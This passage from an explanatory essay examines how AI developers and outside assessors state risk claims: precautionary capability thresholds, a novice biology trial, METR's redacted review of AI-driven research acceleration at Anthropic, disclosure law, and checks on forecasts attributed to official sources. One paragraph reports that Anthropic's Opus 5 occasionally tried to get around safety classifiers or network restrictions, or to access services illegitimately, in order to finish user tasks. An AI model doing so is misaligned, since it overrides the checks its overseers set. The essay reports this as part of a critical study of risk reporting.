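| High by precaution: GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Passed three tests | Success or repeated failure in realistic attacks | Pass marks for the tests, but no probability that the model is High |
| Critical: Astra, cyber | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Independent attempts on other well-defended systems | Test results, but no figure for "many" |
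| CB-1 by precaution: Opus 5 | More capable than earlier models that Anthropic treated the same way | Laboratory trials with novices | No probability that the model is past CB-1 |
| CB-2 not crossed: Opus 5 | Weaker than Mythos 5 | Evidence that Mythos 5 can replace a specialist | Test scores, but no probability that the model is past CB-2 |
| "Very low" alignment risk: Opus 5 | Behaviour in tests and in monitored use | More frequent or more serious misbehaviour | No probability or range in Anthropic's summary |

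The thresholds can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier description of CB-2 concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the current one requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, so a reader comparing "does not cross CB-2" in two system cards should check which version applied to each. The same applies to OpenAI's labels, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August the company was rewriting its framework.

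### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A trial with novices is the most direct way to test a claim like CB-1. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The tasks stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

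These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the novices' chances by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling them.

If AI really had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would have required more than 600 participants.

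In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from the individual tasks, which gave them more data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result isn't significant either, because the range includes 1, which would mean no effect. But if the uncertainty is symmetrical on a log scale, the range implies about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and about a 13% chance that it at least doubled the likelihood of success. The best estimate was that AI helped somewhat, but "no significant difference" sounds like "AI does not help".

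The trial is still strong evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists, since about 95% of participants with AI failed to finish. A report could say, "Mid-2025 AI did not enable most novices to complete the work. It may have helped them modestly, but the trial was too small to tell."

This wording includes the date because Hong and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and the models have improved since. The Astra card includes results from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI for biological risks. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. A higher score on a written test doesn't prove that Astra would help people more in the laboratory, and the trial is a reason to doubt that inference. But a weak result from 2025 doesn't show that a 2026 model is safe. OpenAI acknowledges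 that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change" its decision to treat Astra as High in biology.

### Too alarming or too reassuring?

Sceptics can object that precautionary labels are hype. A company that says it "cannot rule out" an extraordinary ability makes its product sound powerful without having to prove anything. The phrase is also easier to justify when the tests are worse, and a company that did no testing could truthfully say it about any model.

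But the labels have had drawbacks for the companies. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and limited access to its strongest cyber abilities. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Waiting for proof would also be risky, because the first clear proof could be a real attack. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra, and without the precaution it would have spent that time working on a Critical model under weaker controls. The charge of hype is strongest when a company announces the danger but doesn't publish the tests that triggered the label or say what it will do differently.

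A less obvious problem is that a company can keep a precaution in place after it stops trying to find out whether the precaution is needed. Anthropic explains that when safeguards are already in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out a similar danger then. It still can't say with confidence whether its models are past CB-1. Spending less effort on the question may be a sensible use of its testers' time, but governments need an answer in order to plan.

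The opposite complaint is that "very low" and "does not cross" are stronger claims than the tests justify. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious studies, such as trials with human participants, for models that don't advance the frontier. Its judgement of one model can then carry over to later ones, along with any mistake in it. Opus 5 also failed some experiments partly because it wasted hours doing nothing. Mowshowitz objects that no smart user would let that happen, so the failures are weak evidence of what such a user could get out of the model.

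In Anthropic's defence, comparing models is a reasonable way to use limited testing time. If a model is weaker than its predecessor and has the same safeguards, it should not add much risk of the same kind. Anthropic also bases its judgement on real use. It reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that these attempts aimed to finish the user's task.

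A low rate can still mean many incidents, though. In a million completions, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 attempts. The complaint about reassurance is the stronger of the two, because tests that give only a lower bound on ability can show far more easily that a danger exists than that it doesn't. A developer who wants to write "very low" should say how much worse the result could be if the testers missed something.

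### What reporting rules ask for

Two sets of rules deal with some of these problems. STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it should explain which threat a test relates to, and whether a result could show that the ability is present or absent. They should describe how they built and scored the test, which version of the model they used, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities. They should also report the uncertainty in the scores, compare them with human performance, and say what results would have changed their conclusion.

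The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and describe conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. They must also consider a model's tendencies and how people can access it, as well as its abilities. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that explains how its practices fit the code and a California law on AI transparency.

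The code lets developers express their risk estimates in words, so a company can write "low" and still comply. The public may also see less than the AI Office does, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. Signatories can also remove sensitive details. STREAM recommends publishing more detail, but it covers only the tests, not the whole judgement about risk.

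### A template

This statement about an invented model can serve as a template. It starts with the sentence people are most likely to quote.

> We do not know whether Model M would help a novice make a biological weapon, so we are guarding it as if it would. With its safeguards off, it passed the marks we had set in advance on three of four written tests. In a laboratory trial of 400 novices in September 2026, 9% of those who used the model completed the tasks, compared with 7% of those who used only the internet. The 95% interval runs from about two-thirds of the internet-only success rate to two and a half times that rate. In 2,000 other test tasks, the model never sought dangerous material on its own initiative. With its safeguards on, outside testers got useful help in 6 of 500 attempts. We put the chance that someone uses the model in an attack that kills more than 1,000 people in the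 next year at about 1 in 5,000. We have low confidence in this figure because nobody has tested every step such an attacker would need. We will reconsider the classification if a larger trial shows that the model makes success at most 1.2 times as likely. We will withdraw the model if testers find a reusable way around its safeguards. This statement covers the version released on 1 October 2026 and uses the thresholds we published in April 2026.

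## When the developer holds the evidence

Outsiders can test a released model, at least roughly, by using it. They can't check a company's claim that AI is speeding up its own research this way, because the evidence is in training records, staff interviews and the scores of unreleased models. The claim matters for safety because if each model helps to build the next one sooner, dangerous abilities could arrive before the company or any government is ready for them.

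METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks that METR staff spent studying internal data and interviewing employees. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checks what Anthropic told the public in August. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from both.

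### Who gains from which answer

Anthropic had reasons to want either a high or a low figure. It planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the biggest such offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors might pay more for a company whose AI makes its researchers twice as fast. But Anthropic has set a threshold for research speed. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that by the time its models reach that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. If it admits to crossing the threshold, it has to show that it took those steps. Readers therefore can't correct for Anthropic's self-interest just by adjusting its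 figure up or down.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything a company publishes, either. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed a serious lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presented it as more important than anything else in the document.

METR has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses, because it needs their permission to come back. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessing companies, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to run them. Anthropic also invited METR in. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

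### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's threshold, as quoted in the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, is "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic has updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so anyone comparing the two reports should check which version each one uses.

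METR read the public report, a private version and much other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

"Understates" gives the direction of the gap between the public report and METR's view, but not its size. "Plausible" is even vaguer. The public would have learned more from "We think there is a 40% chance that the July models had crossed the threshold", which reveals no trade secret.

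Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' report, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that the threshold seems to have "already been crossed". METR was judging the July models and Cotra was writing in November, so her view doesn't contradict the review. A headline that merged the two would backdate her opinion by about four months.

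### Taking METR's estimate apart

METR's best-known conclusion is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Several other figures circulated with it, and they are based on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Test scores and a fitted trend |
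| The same comparison without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times | Test scores and a fitted trend |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, compared with the earlier pace | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 | METR's judgement |
| Share of the acceleration that comes from using AI | About 80% | METR's guess |
| Productivity of staff with the best internal model, compared with no AI | About 12 times | Staff's own estimates |

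The 1.9 comes closest to a measurement. METR calculated it from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 1.7 appeared in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models. The 1.7 is also well inside METR's interval, so the difference doesn't show that progress sped up between the two documents.

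Outsiders can't test the unreleased Anthropic models whose scores suggest that progress has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, the last of which finished training in September or October. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could still argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but a sceptic has to take their scores on trust from Anthropic, which built the models, and from METR, which saw the data.

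The result also depends on where analysts place the bend in the trend. When Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos Preview with the same kind of index in April 2026, it estimated that growth became about 1.9 times as fast if the bend was at Claude Opus 4.5, and about 4.3 times as fast if it was at Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later. A confidence interval calculated for one bend point would not cover the uncertainty about which point was right. With only a few models after the bend, one strong release could change the ratio a lot.

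The earlier rate matters just as much, because it is the ratio's denominator. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by 15 points a year before the bend and 28.5 points a year after it, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If 20 points a year would have been normal before the bend, the same later rate gives a ratio of about 1.4.

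METR also warns that the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it could overstate how much the models have improved at other work. But METR notes that the index has at times understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates had recently risen again.

The overall estimate of "about twice" takes these doubts into account, and METR presents it as a subjective conclusion. Most people on the project came to believe it, but *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, shows that they still disagreed among themselves. METR wrote that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, but gave no probability for that range.

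### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Other explanations remain, such as new staff, new data or a research breakthrough. METR thinks these probably played a large part in late 2025, but that most of the present acceleration comes from AI. It guesses that AI's share is about 80%, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

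The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

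AI can speed up some tasks far more than it speeds up the whole project. Suppose half of a project's time goes on writing code and analysing results, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If waiting takes up 80% of the time, the project goes only 1.2 times as fast. METR says its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but an estimated 12-fold speed-up on part of the work is consistent with almost any modest speed-up overall.

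METR (2026) had objected to this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic has been careful about at least one of its own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

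These distinctions affect whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In August the company compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's "about twice" is relative to the past speed of that research, whatever caused the change. The table below converts one measure into the other, assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the increase and made no difference before October 2025.

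| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace if AI had added nothing | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

On METR's central estimate, then, AI would be making Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast, short of a doubling. But researchers were already using AI before October 2025. If it had made them 1.2 times as fast in that period, October's pace would be 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 times the rate without AI, although AI wouldn't be responsible for the whole increase. So people who agree on every figure in METR's report could conclude that Anthropic is past the line if they count all the acceleration, or that it isn't quite there if they count only AI's share.

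I would give the 80% less weight than anything else in this calculation, because it is a guess and the public can't read the reasoning behind it.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

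METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The public can't weigh that evidence or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so it has to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR thinks ideal. The ambiguity makes this a bigger problem, because if the evidence were a single decisive number, readers would only have to trust METR to copy it correctly.

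METR's other work shows how much the effect of redactions can vary.

| Work by METR | What the developer removed | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 | Details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report | None |
| October 2026 review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Nothing | None |
| November 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Readers can't check the main conclusions |

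Lucas Sato listed the GPT-5 redactions in a forum comment when a reader asked about them. For the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They said they made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions. Readers can therefore learn little from a developer's right to redact until they know how the developer used it.

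Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

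His argument is strong for details such as which training method produced the largest gain, but it would be much weaker for facts that no rival could use, such as how METR's staff divided over the estimate. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, so the public has reason to want someone else to confirm that each redaction was necessary. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. A less drastic option would be to have a second assessor read it under the same terms and publish only whether they agree.

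McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy on dangerous capabilities. To settle the argument about the threshold, Anthropic needs to specify in that analysis whether the doubling refers to all acceleration or only to AI's share, and which period counts as the time before AI assistance.

### What happened to the range

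Infobae reported METR's estimate as a range of 1.3 to 3 on 6 November, one day after publication, so those figures are not a late correction. If another early account gives 1.5 to 2.5, its writer is more likely to have confused METR's range with the index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 than to have quoted text that METR later changed.

The meaning of the range also changed as people repeated it. METR had named two values that would not surprise it. Infobae wrote that the true figure could be between them, and Rodriguez wrote that it could be "anywhere between" them, which makes them sound like limits. In his summary, Mowshowitz labelled the range "CI", short for confidence interval, although the range came from judgement and the real confidence interval was for the index. He quoted METR's sentence further down, so anyone who read that far could spot the difference.

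KSL, ETV Bharat and NDTV carried much the same news story, which NDTV titled *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, but gives no range for the figure. NDTV's version does mention the redactions and the disagreement within METR. A summary at the top of KSL's page makes a different mistake. It describes Anthropic as "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year", which confuses speed with acceleration. A car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour has doubled its speed, but it may not be accelerating any harder than before.

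The Indian Express kept the index's interval by quoting METR's full sentence. Infobae did best overall. It gave both ranges, called the 80% very uncertain and explained that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, but it stated without qualification in its headline that the models were advancing at double the earlier speed.

The German reprint shows how a vague estimate can lend authority to a precise one. In his introduction, the editor Patrick Wood notes that METR uses the word "acceleration" 153 times, and he finds METR's argument sound. He then shortens his own estimate of the doubling time of AI capabilities from 3.1 months to 3.0. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 cannot support an adjustment of three days.

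### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the models that require the most computing power from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and not mislead the public about whether they follow it. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

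METR found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, but this falls far short of showing that Anthropic broke this law. A court would have to decide whether the statement was materially misleading and whether it concerned catastrophic risk or the legally required framework, which need not be the same document as a company's voluntary policy. METR also called it only "plausible" that the models had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic may have reasonably believed that they hadn't.

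SB 53 lets developers redact required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These duties cover only documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so an assessor such as METR has to negotiate similar terms for the assessments it publishes.

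The largest developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Faster research raises this kind of risk, so the state may learn things that the public doesn't. But the developer writes the summary and still holds the evidence.

US securities law, which applies once a company sells shares, treats statements about the present and the future differently. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from some private lawsuits over "forward-looking statements", such as plans and projections. A company can qualify by labelling the statement as forward-looking and naming important factors that could make it wrong. As passed, the act excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

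In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that even a sincere opinion in a share registration document can mislead investors. This can happen if the company leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

Here is how these rules would apply to three invented statements.

| Statement to investors | Kind of claim | Main legal question |
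|---|---|---|
| "AI has doubled the speed of our research." | Present fact | Is it true, and does it leave out something that makes it misleading? |
| "We believe AI has doubled the speed of our research." | Opinion | Does the company believe it, and is the basis what investors would assume? |
| "AI will double the speed of our research by 2028." | Forward-looking | Did the company name the main things that could prevent it, and does the protection apply? |

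If a company's only evidence for the second statement is a staff poll, or a benchmark trend that covers only easily checked tasks, it would be wise to say so.

The requirement to name important factors resembles good forecasting practice, in which a forecaster states the assumptions behind a date. In share documents, though, lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong without attaching probabilities, so investors learn little about which risks the company expects. They can learn more by comparing what the company tells them with what it writes in its safety reports. If it claims a doubling in its prospectus and denies one in a risk report, investors should first check whether both statements refer to the same quantity and the same month. If they do, the company should explain the contradiction.

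### What an outside assessor should disclose

An assessor who can't publish the evidence can still publish a lot about how they reached their conclusions:

- who asked for the assessment, who paid for it, and what else the assessor receives from the company, including free use of its models
- which models and dates it covers
- what information the assessor asked for and didn't get, and who chose the people to interview
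- whether the company could veto, redact or comment on the text, and what changed as a result
- which conclusions rest on public evidence, which on confidential evidence and which mainly on judgement
- whether the redacted evidence would, on balance, raise or lower a reader's estimate
- how far members of the team disagreed, preferably with each person's estimate from before they discussed it
- a dated record of every change after publication

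METR already does much of this. It described the kinds of data it saw, noted that about 15 interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and disclosed that Anthropic had withheld relevant information in a few cases. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions.

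Mowshowitz infers from METR's remarks that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but readers shouldn't have to infer which way the missing evidence points. An assessor could tell them while revealing almost nothing to a rival, for example by writing, "The redacted evidence made us more confident that the speed-up is real, and did not change our estimate of its size."

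Assessors should agree on these disclosures with the company before seeing any data, because once the company knows the findings, it knows which disclosures would embarrass it. The agreement should let the assessor announce that the work took place even if the company vetoes the report. Otherwise the public will see only the assessments that companies were willing to release, and won't be able to tell whether a run of favourable ones means that the companies are careful or that unfavourable ones were withheld.

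## Checking predictions that cite official sources

When a forecast cites a police agency or a government department, readers can usually check it against the original document. UTS (2026), the website of the University of Technology Sydney, reported in September that Europol, the European Union's police agency, had predicted in 2022 that AI would generate 92% of the material on the internet. Europol's figure was 90%, and it came from the head of a company that sells AI-made video, who was talking only about video.

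An official name can end up on a claim it doesn't support in five ways:

- The document doesn't exist.
- The document exists but doesn't contain the claim.
- An official body supplied data, and someone else drew the conclusion.
- An official body paid for the work but didn't endorse it.
- The document describes a scenario, and other people repeat it as a prediction.

### A document that nobody can find

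In August 2024 the People's Voice, a website with a record of publishing misinformation, ran the headline "WEF Document Confirms 6 Billion Humans Will Die in 2025". *No evidence of a World Economic Forum document* (Czopek, 2024), a PolitiFact fact-check, found no sign of this document. The claim's real source was Deagel, a website that had published population forecasts for 2025 and told readers that it relied on "Internet gurus" and "unsigned reports".

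Deagel hadn't forecast six billion deaths either. *No World Economic Forum document says that six billion people will die* (Haag, 2024) reports that Deagel's forecast was about migration and an alleged financial collapse. AAP FactCheck's *Depopulation projections a dystopian fantasy* describes an archived version in which Western populations shrink while those of India, Brazil and Indonesia grow. Six billion is 73% of the world's 8.2 billion people, far more than live in Western countries. Anyone who opened Deagel's table could have seen that it didn't support the headline.

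An older version of the table, which The Journal traced back to at least 2014, shows the US population falling 78%, to a little over 69 million. That implies a starting population of about 315 million, which anyone can copy correctly from official statistics. The predicted fall came from Deagel's belief that Western finance would collapse, so citing a statistical office for the starting population does not support the prediction.

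The website Deagel called its forecast "nothing more than a model whether flawed or correct", Czopek reports. Deagel's record is a better guide to how far to trust the forecast than this disclaimer. In 2012 it predicted that the US population would fall to 248 million by 2020, but the population reached about 330 million. People have nevertheless passed the website off as a secret US intelligence agency and as a group linked to the United Nations, according to AAP FactCheck.

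Even a prediction on a government website may not come from the government. *Deagel 2025 Forecast by Country A Global Outlook*, an article that calls the forecast "fascinating", is on the .gov website of Carmi, a small city in Illinois. The same article is on data.shamiri.institute with many words replaced by synonyms, so "birth rates" became "delivery charges". Spammers probably put the article on Carmi's site without the city's knowledge.

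### Official data and a private conclusion

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation over the next 10 to 20 years. According to *Oops* (2022), an article from the Washington think tank ITIF, they scored more than 600 occupations for risk using US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on how complex each occupation's tasks are. The data describe what people do at work, but Frey and Osborne made their own estimate of what machines could take over.

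Some who repeated the figure presented jobs at risk as likely losses. The New Statesman stayed close to the original, reporting that 47% of jobs would be "at risk". The American Action Forum, a policy institute, wrote that they "could be lost", and ITIF wrote that they "would likely be eliminated". But layoffs don't follow automatically from what machines can do, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued about software engineers. If employers eventually automated a third of the jobs at high risk, about 16% of US jobs would be lost, and 47% could still be a correct estimate of the share exposed to automation.

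ITIF was attacking the figure when it compared its own version with nine years of US employment and said in its title that the job losses "Didn't Happen". However, the 20 years run until 2033, and Frey and Osborne had estimated a risk. ITIF's criticism is fair when applied to the many people who had treated the 47% as a forecast of job losses, but ITIF also treated it as one.

Official bodies then gave the number more weight. The New Statesman reports that President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England adopted the method, which gave a figure of 35% for the UK. Applying a method to another country's data also carries over its assumptions, so their use of it doesn't independently confirm the original number. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines* found that most headlines about massive job losses came from this one study, which other researchers had cited more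 than 4,300 times by 2019.

Economists at the OECD tested one of the assumptions. They looked at the tasks within each job instead of assuming that a machine could do either all of an occupation or none of it. On that basis, only 9% of US jobs were at risk, according to a London School of Economics blog, and the economists thought even this probably overstated the losses to come. Their result is better evidence about the 47% figure than any number of citations, because the test could have come out differently.

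### Paying for a report without endorsing it

In November 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI to write a report on the risks of AI. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded the year before. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people who work in or around AI. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), has a notice on its title page that the authors' views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State".

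A Claims Journal headline (2024) cited a "Government Commissioned Report" for the claim that "AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction". The headline is accurate, since the government did commission the report, but readers who don't see the report's title page will probably think the government reached this conclusion. The State Department told The Washington Times (2024) that the assessment did not explicitly represent the views of the US government.

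Such notices may be routine, and officials may have agreed with much of the report. The notice shows only that the department hadn't adopted the findings, so it would also be wrong to write that the department rejected them. The commission is evidence that officials thought the subject worth paying for. The interviews are evidence of what people in the field worry about, although the strength of that evidence depends on how Gladstone chose the interviewees.

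The same report also shows how easily a scenario can become a prediction. WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* quotes its phrase "extinction-level threat to the human species" and explains that it applies to the worst case. If an editor cuts "in the worst-case scenario", the sentence says flatly that AI threatens extinction. Attributing it to "a US government report" also credits the government with a claim it never made. Newspapers dropped AI 2027's qualifications in much the same way when they treated 2027 as a firm prediction.

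### How repetition adds authority

In 2009 Greenberg described three ways scientific papers can give a claim unfounded authority. Authors leave out papers that weaken the claim, cite papers that repeat it without adding data, and turn "hypothesis into fact through citation alone".

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes these conclusions and applies the method to an operation that removes bowel cancer after it has spread to the lungs. The paper maps the citations among 72 papers, including 51 follow-up studies of patients. Authors who believed in the operation repeatedly cited one another, and only two cited a paper that questioned whether it works.

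*Selective citation in scientific literature* measured such a bias in studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used to make plastics. Papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to receive a citation as papers reporting none. If the two kinds of paper were equally common, someone who found studies only by following citations would get 60% reporting harm and 40% reporting none. Counting citations is therefore a poor way to judge whether the chemical is harmful. The difference in citations doesn't prove that the chemical is safe, though, because the papers reporting harm might have been better.

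Distortion often starts before a journalist is involved. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Exaggeration in the news was strongly associated with similar exaggeration in the release. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the comparison with later releases, looking for exaggerated advice and causal claims, and for conclusions about people drawn from non-human studies. They also note that in the earlier work, exaggerated releases didn't appear to attract more coverage, so press officers may gain little by exaggerating.

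Universities may have become more careful after Sumner's paper. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of the releases it examined overstated causation in 2014, and 13% did in 2015. The 95% intervals (16–45% and 6–25%) overlap, and the researchers accept that the fall could be a natural fluctuation. News stories didn't improve significantly.

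All these studies concern medicine and health. The same thing could easily happen with AI, where a company's blog post or a university's web page often serves as a press release. Checking only whether a newspaper copied the announcement correctly would miss an exaggeration in the announcement itself.

Using an AI assistant to find sources adds another step where errors can enter. EU DisinfoLab, which tracks disinformation, describes a German test that put 675 queries to five systems. ChatGPT and Perplexity mainly used journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries relied more on government and civil society sources. Claude several times cited websites from the Kremlin-linked Pravda network. Preferring government websites helps only if the assistant can distinguish a government's own statement from something like the Deagel article on Carmi's site. An assistant can find a document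 quickly, but the reader still has to open it to check what it says and who published it.

### Six checks, in order

1. Find the named document. Look for it on the organisation's own website, by title if the claim gives one. A logo or a screenshot isn't enough.
2. Find the sentence. Search the document for the number, then read the whole paragraph and any footnote.
3. Identify who speaks. It may be the official body, a contractor, the people who answered a survey, or someone in a footnote. Keep following the footnotes until they reach whoever made the estimate.
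4. Look for the probability and the date. Note every "may", "could" and "up to", and what the number is a percentage of.
5. Ask what would prove it wrong. If no result could, the claim isn't yet a forecast.
6. Search for a correction. Look for a later edition, a fact-check, or a newer statement by the same forecaster.

Doing the checks in this order saves time, because someone who can't find the document doesn't need to check its probabilities. The first two checks usually take a few minutes and would have caught the errors about the World Economic Forum and Europol.

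### The checks applied to "90% of the internet"

The Brussels Times' *Half of new online articles written by AI, research shows* gives a common version of the Europol claim, that a 2022 Europol report estimates AI will generate about 90% of all online content by 2026. The claim refers to a real report, Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), which is about deepfakes (convincing fake video, images or sound made with AI).

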